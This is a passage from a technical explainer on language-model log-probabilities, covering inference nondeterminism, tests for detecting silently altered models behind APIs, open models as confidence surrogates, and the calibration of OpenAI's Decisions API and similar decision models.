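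Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured the effect on text in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, which should always give the same answer, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

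These counts also show why repeated answers at a temperature of 0 are a poor measure of uncertainty. Rounding can change the choice only if the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. The model therefore gave the two wordings almost the same probability, yet one appeared in 99.2% of the answers.

Log-probabilities can vary more in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small part of the network, the router, scores groups of parameters ("experts") and selects those with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router selects, which sends the token through different parameters. Fireworks can return a record of these selections, a feature it offers mainly to customers training models.

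### How much the variation matters

The size of the rounding differences can be roughly estimated from the number format. Many servers use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125. If a server stores its logits in this format, a one-step rounding difference changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of e^0.125, or about 1.13. A 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, and a probability of 90% becomes 89% or 91%. A program that accepts only answers with a probability above 90% could accept an answer on one request and reject it on the next.

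Average logprobs over many tokens are steadier than sums. If each logprob varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the others, the per-token average over a 100-token answer has a standard deviation of only 0.05/√100 = 0.005, which will rarely affect how answers rank. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, so the answer's probability is typically off by a factor of 1.6. Real errors may not be independent, because a rounding difference early in the text can affect every later token.

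Averaging the logprobs from several requests reduces this noise, as long as the text being scored is the same each time. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the logprob of each token fluctuated around a stable average. Averaging can't correct a difference between hosts, such as one host using a quantised version of the model, because that difference is the same in every request.

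### Detecting a changed model

Hosts can quantise or retrain a model without telling customers. Gao and colleagues developed a test for such changes that needs only text. It collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from the published weights, and measures the similarity of two answers by the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set - 2 × average similarity between the sets

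If answers match at 20 positions on average within each set but at only 17 between the sets, the statistic is 20 + 20 - (2 × 17) = 6. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the statistic should be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, with ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. In simulations, the median chance of detecting a quantised or watermarked model was 77.4%. The test could also detect retraining on material unrelated to the prompts. For example, brief training on computer code detectably changed Llama-3 8B's continuations of Wikipedia passages.

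They then tested 31 combinations of host and Llama model in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from Meta's released weights. The test has a 5% false alarm rate, so only one or two would have failed by chance, and most of the 11 differences were real. Some of these APIs were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. A faulty implementation of a sampling setting would also fail the test, so the result does not show that the hosts intended to deceive anyone. The other 20 may also differ from Meta's weights, because the test misses some changes.

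*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to official models. At one service, the outputs of both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. As a partial safeguard against such services, Moonshot lets customers send a random code with a request, and its Kimi API returns a signature that proves it handled the request. The signature covers the code, the time and the requested model's name, but not the text of the answer, so it can't prove that a reseller passed the answer on unchanged.

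Logprobs make monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" ten times and request one token of output each time. They later do the same again and compare the average logprob of each token on the list:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ - b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the earlier and later requests. If a token is missing from a list, they substitute the lowest logprob on that list. To test whether S is larger than chance would explain, they shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups many times and check how often the shuffled groups give an equal or larger S.

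They evaluated this on 290 versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, altered by retraining, adding random noise to the parameters or setting some parameters to zero. The table compares the method with Gao and colleagues' test and with a standard set of 100 algebra questions. The AUROC is the chance that an altered model gets a larger test statistic than an unaltered one.

| Method | AUROC | Smallest share of deleted parameters it reliably detected | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
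|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is very large. All three methods had difficulty with LoRA, a form of retraining that adds a small number of new parameters.

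Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 models on ten commercial services every hour for over four months. On six of these services, which hosted 147 of the models, they found 36 likely changes, or a little more than one per model per year. Fireworks had the highest rate (2.2) and Chutes the lowest of the six (0.8). The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and the hosts did not confirm the changes. Any of these could shift the logprobs enough to make a customer's threshold wrong, so customers who rely on a threshold should run a similar check and retest the threshold after an alarm.

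This kind of monitoring is possible only where the API returns logprobs. Customers of GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3 models have to compare texts, which costs far more and misses small changes.

### Open models as surrogates for closed ones

The simpler way to use a surrogate is to ask an open model the question and treat its confidence in its own answer as a measure of how hard the question is. The user can also give the open model the closed model's answer and read the probability it assigns to that answer. For longer answers, this requires a host that scores supplied text, but for multiple-choice questions a top-k list that includes the answer's letter is enough.

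Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tested surrogates in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, when neither GPT-4 nor Claude returned logprobs. On 12 question sets, they compared GPT-4's stated confidence with the probabilities of open models such as Llama 2. They measured average accuracy as the user discards more of the least confident answers. For GPT-4, random confidence scores would reach about 73.5% on this measure, so its values are not comparable with AUROC values.

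GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%. The surrogate's probabilities did better on nine of the 12 sets, even though they came from a weaker model. Combining the two scores gave the best result, 84.6%, probably in part because it broke ties between answers with the same stated confidence.

These figures are for models from 2023, and stated confidence has improved since then. HALT, a more recent detector by Shapiro and colleagues, used Llama 3.1 8B as a surrogate for the models that wrote the responses. Its AUROC of 0.72 shows that a small open model's probabilities contain information about errors in other models' text. But HALT needed labelled responses for training, and a customer who simply averaged the surrogate's logprobs would probably get worse results.

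A surrogate works when the same questions are hard for both models. Suppose a surrogate has high confidence on half of a set of questions and low confidence on the other half, and the closed model gets 95% of the first half right and 65% of the second. Using the surrogate's confidence to rank the closed model's answers would give an AUROC of 0.73. If a newer closed model got 95% right in both halves, the AUROC would fall to 0.5, even though the surrogate had not changed.

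Two models can differ greatly in accuracy on some subjects. On Michael and colleagues' law school admission questions, o3's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, so o3 was right and GPT-4o wrong on at least 61% of the questions. As a surrogate for o3, GPT-4o would rank a wrong answer above o3's correct one on most of the test.

For longer answers, the surrogate's logprobs also depend on how closely the closed model's style matches its own. Asking the surrogate whether the answer is true, as in P(True), reduces the influence of wording. Choosing a surrogate from the same developer might also help. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family produce more similar text than models of the same size from different families. However, they compared continuations of Wikipedia passages, and models that write similarly don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

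A surrogate also needs the same information the closed model had, including any retrieved documents. Otherwise, its uncertainty may only reflect the missing information. The surrogate should answer without reasoning where possible, because reasoning can push its answer probabilities close to 1. Customers can turn reasoning off with DeepSeek but not with K3.1 Pro.

The customer has to set the threshold from the closed model's results. Together AI warns in its guide to logprobs that a confidence of 0.7 from one model isn't the same as 0.7 from another. A few hundred of the closed model's answers, already known to be right or wrong, are enough for a first comparison of the surrogate's confidence with the closed model's stated confidence. If the surrogate adds no information beyond the stated confidence, the extra call isn't worth paying for.

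### Choosing a model for its log-probabilities

A customer who needs logprobs can also use an open-weight model for the task itself. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

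The closed models that still return logprobs are more than three months old. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, its newest model for which customers have reported them, in March 2026, and Google's Gemini 2.5 is older. Raschka estimates that K3.1 Pro is roughly level with the best closed models of early September, so it is probably more capable than any OpenAI or Google model known to return logprobs. It also returns lists of up to 20 tokens, which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not in users' tests.

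The gap between the models on a particular task may be larger than their average gap across benchmarks, so the customer should compare them on that task first. K3.1 Pro also has to reason before it answers, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants the probability of a direct answer. A somewhat weaker model that can answer without reasoning, such as DeepSeek's, may give more useful logprobs.

Together AI suggests sending each request to a cheap model first and passing it to a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is low. In its example, a model that sorts emails into four categories has a confidence of about 0.99 for a clear case and often 0.5 to 0.7 for ambiguous ones. The stronger model can be a closed one that returns no logprobs. Unlike a surrogate, the cheap model scores its own answer, so the method doesn't require the same questions to be hard for both models.

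## OpenAI's Decisions API: probabilities for questions with fixed answers

OpenAI does not return log-probabilities (logprobs) for GPT-6 Astra, but since October 2026 it has sold probabilities through a separate service, the Decisions API. A customer supplies a question, its allowed answers and some context, and GPT-6 Luna returns probabilities instead of text. Because these are Luna's probabilities for the customer's question, they do not measure how uncertain another model was when it wrote an answer.

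### What a customer sends and receives

OpenAI released the Decisions API in beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October. OpenAI says it is up to ten times as fast as GPT-6 Luna through the Responses API (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Customers can send text, images or structured data (JSON). A request can contain up to 400 questions, twice the beta limit, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

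| Question type | What the customer defines | What Luna returns |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | A condition | The estimated probability that the condition is true |
| Choice | A set of options | The selected option, with a probability for every option |
| Score | The ordered levels of a rubric | A rating against those levels |

Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, gives an example of a predicate. The request contained a photograph of two pelicans and the question "Does this image contain any mammals?" The result was:

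`{"type": "predicate", "name": "evaluation", "probability": 0.0}`

The fields are the type of question, its name and the probability that the answer is yes. Willison sent the request through a plugin, so OpenAI's response may contain more fields than the plugin prints.

The 0.0 is presumably a rounded number. Zero has no logarithm, so a program that converts these probabilities to logprobs must first set a minimum above zero. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which compares models' probabilities with exactly known probabilities, limited every value to between 0.001 and 0.999. This changed only 19 of Luna's values, compared with 731 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, so Luna seldom returned 0 or 1 in that test. This contradicts a second-hand report in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026) that OpenAI returns only 1.0 or 0.0 for yes/no questions. Very easy questions, like the one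 about the pelicans, could give that impression.

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output. A thousand requests of 500 input tokens each would cost 5 cents, far less than repeated sampling from a reasoning model would.

### Jev, the earlier service

The Decisions API follows the design of Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe opened to early users on 15 September 2026. Jev has the same three question types and calls the yes/no type "Noul". It accepts only text and costs $0.042 per million input tokens. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" and says it was trained with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The paper also reports that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward.

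Two of Jev's output fields are easy to misread as probabilities. For a choice between K options, the "confidence" field rescales the probability of the most likely option, as *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) sets out:

c = (max pₖ - 1/K) / (1 - 1/K)

With four options and a top probability of 0.70, the confidence is 0.60. The "score" field is an average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities, according to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026). If the levels run from 0 to 2, a score of 1 could mean that Jev assigned all the probability to the middle level or split it evenly between the top and bottom levels, so the full list of probabilities is needed to tell which.

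TypeSafe promises calibrated probabilities, but Jev's calibration varies by task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 over 33 datasets, about the same as the 0.075 of an ordinary open Qwen model. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) found that only 66% of the search results to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. A temperature correction fitted on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

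Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare also sell decision models. Google followed in November 2026 with Gemini Decision 1, which Owen says costs the same as OpenAI's service. OpenAI and Google, the two companies that withdrew token logprobs from their newest general models, now both sell probabilities for fixed answers.

### What OpenAI says about the probabilities

In its announcement, OpenAI says the service "focuses Luna's intelligence on questions with bounded answers", which fits at least two designs. Luna might receive the options as labels, with the service comparing the logits of the label tokens, as some open imitations of Jev do, or OpenAI might have trained a separate output for decisions. The description also leaves unclear whether Luna reasons before it decides and whether OpenAI adjusts the probabilities afterwards. The speed and the free output only suggest that Luna generates little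 or no reasoning text.

The design matters because probabilities obtained by comparing label tokens shift with the wording and order of the options, as the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes. A customer can test for the effect of order by sending the same options in several orders, and can average the results if they differ.

OpenAI calls a predicate an estimate of the probability that a condition is true. This is a weaker claim about calibration than TypeSafe's promise, since an estimate can be systematically too high. In its guide to the service, *Decisions*, OpenAI advises customers to set thresholds with labelled examples from their own application. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, suggests using answers a business has already stored, such as which team resolved a support ticket. The customer should first check that the stored answer is correct and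 that it answers the question put to the model.

If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, a customer could calculate the threshold for flagging a case from costs alone. When a missed failure costs nine times as much as a false alarm, flagging every case with a failure probability above 1/(1 + 9) = 10% minimizes the expected cost. If cases with a stated probability of 10% actually fail 3% or 25% of the time, this threshold is wrong, and the customer can discover that only by using labelled examples.

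### Independent tests of Luna

The most detailed evidence on calibration comes from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). The table groups Luna's 1,271 answers by the probability of the selected option.

| Probability | Answers | Mean probability | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57 | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 54.4% | 64.0% |
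| 0.6–0.7 | 39 | 64.6% | 48.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 64 | 73.6% | 65.6% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 82 | 85.1% | 76.8% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 979 | 99.1% | 97.3% |

Overall, the mean probability was 91.6% and the accuracy was 89.2%. The expected calibration error, calculated from the counts, is low at about 0.03. But Luna was overconfident in the top group, making 26 errors when the probabilities implied about nine, which is a problem for anyone who accepts confident answers automatically. The middle groups are too small for firm conclusions. For example, only 39 answers had probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, so the true accuracy in that group could be anywhere from 34% to 64%.

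The probabilities were also useful for ranking answers. If answers in the same group count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.84. A customer who sent every answer with a probability below 0.9 to a human would review 23% of the answers and catch 81% of the errors.

Luna was less well calibrated at recognising emotions in text in several languages. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.090 for OpenAI's service. Estimating a correction temperature on half of each test set and applying it to the other half reduced the ECE to 0.041. The temperature was about 1.4, which changes a 90%–10% split to 83%–17%. This correction is possible because the service returns a probability for every option, whereas a top-k list may omit some.

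Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested how well six decision models detect failures in 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had labelled each log as passing or failing. OpenAI's service was the best at separating passing logs from failing ones. It was also one of three that could reach at least 80% on both precision (the share of flagged logs that had failed) and recall (the share of failed logs that it flagged). Because the test used only 100 logs from one application, the order of the models could easily change on another task.

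Husain and Saha also warn against keeping the default threshold of 0.50. A model that gave every failing log 0.40 and every passing log 0.10 would separate them perfectly but would flag nothing at 0.50.

OpenAI chose the customer statements in its announcement, so they are a different kind of evidence. Box, a document storage company, reports that the service routed 30 insurance certificates about five times faster than the Responses API, with the same accuracy. Thirty cases are too few to establish a low error rate, since even 30 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of 9%. Box also sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers, but its statement doesn't report how well calibrated the confidence is.

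### Refusals and questions with several right answers

Luna sometimes returns no probabilities. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), it refused 11.7% of 168,322 questions without giving a reason. It refused 46% of questions with randomly chosen options and 0.6% of yes/no questions. When the researchers added either a fitting option or "none of the above" to one refused request, Luna answered, so refusals probably occur mostly when no option fits. Customers can add "none of the above" to their lists, and their programs should record a refusal as a missing value rather than a probability of zero.

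Choice probabilities are also hard to interpret when more than one option is right. On questions about which software tool to use, the same paper reports a gap of 55 percentage points between correct options. The gap was 79 points between identical copies of one option, which differed only in position. A low choice probability therefore doesn't mean an option is wrong. A customer who wants to know which of several labels apply to a document should ask a separate predicate for each label. For Jev, *Typed Decision Models* cites one study in which the probabilities from separate yes/no questions, rescaled to add up to 1, were much better calibrated than those from a single choice.

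### Compared with a token log-probability and P(True)

Choice probabilities avoid some of the difficulties with top-k lists because they apply to options the customer has defined, whereas token logprobs apply to particular pieces of text. The customer who wanted probabilities for ten document types could offer all ten as options and get one for each, including "whitepaper", which takes more than one token.

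The service may also be practical for estimating small probabilities, since one predicate could replace hundreds of samples. The customer would still have to check with labelled examples whether a returned 0.01 means about 1%. Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never fell below 0.01 in 2.4 million answers, so its lowest value could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

The Decisions API can't replace logprobs for open-ended text. It doesn't return sequence log-probability, perplexity or token entropy, and it can't measure how likely a model was to write a text the customer supplies.

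A predicate most closely resembles P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. With P(True), the user writes the whole prompt, can add worked examples and sees the probabilities before any rescaling. A predicate is a single number, which OpenAI may have rescaled. P(True) is also normally used to question a model about its own answer, whereas the Decisions API always uses Luna.

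### Grading another model's answers

A customer can use the service to check free-text answers from a model that returns no logprobs, such as GPT-6 Astra. The request would contain the original question, Astra's answer, any documents Astra had used, and a predicate such as "The answer is correct." For a long answer, the customer could split it into claims and send a predicate for each, up to 400 in one request. Husain and Saha's experiment tested this kind of use by asking decision models to find errors in another system's work.

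The result measures Luna's assessment of the text, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in 78% of calls and "Sydney" in 22%, and Luna gives the two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Luna would return the same probabilities if the model answered "Canberra" in 51% or 99% of calls, because Luna receives only the finished answer.

The two quantities can differ in either direction. If both models have learned the same false fact, Luna will give the wrong answer a high probability. If Astra solves a hard problem through long reasoning and gets the same result every time, Luna may give that result a low probability because it can't verify the solution quickly. The method works best where the grader can detect the stronger model's errors. A customer can test this in the same way as for an open surrogate model.

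To measure Astra's own uncertainty, for example as discrete semantic entropy, the customer has to sample several answers from Astra. The customer can then use Luna to identify which answers mean the same thing, and one request can include every pair among 28 answers. Luna affects only how the answers are grouped.
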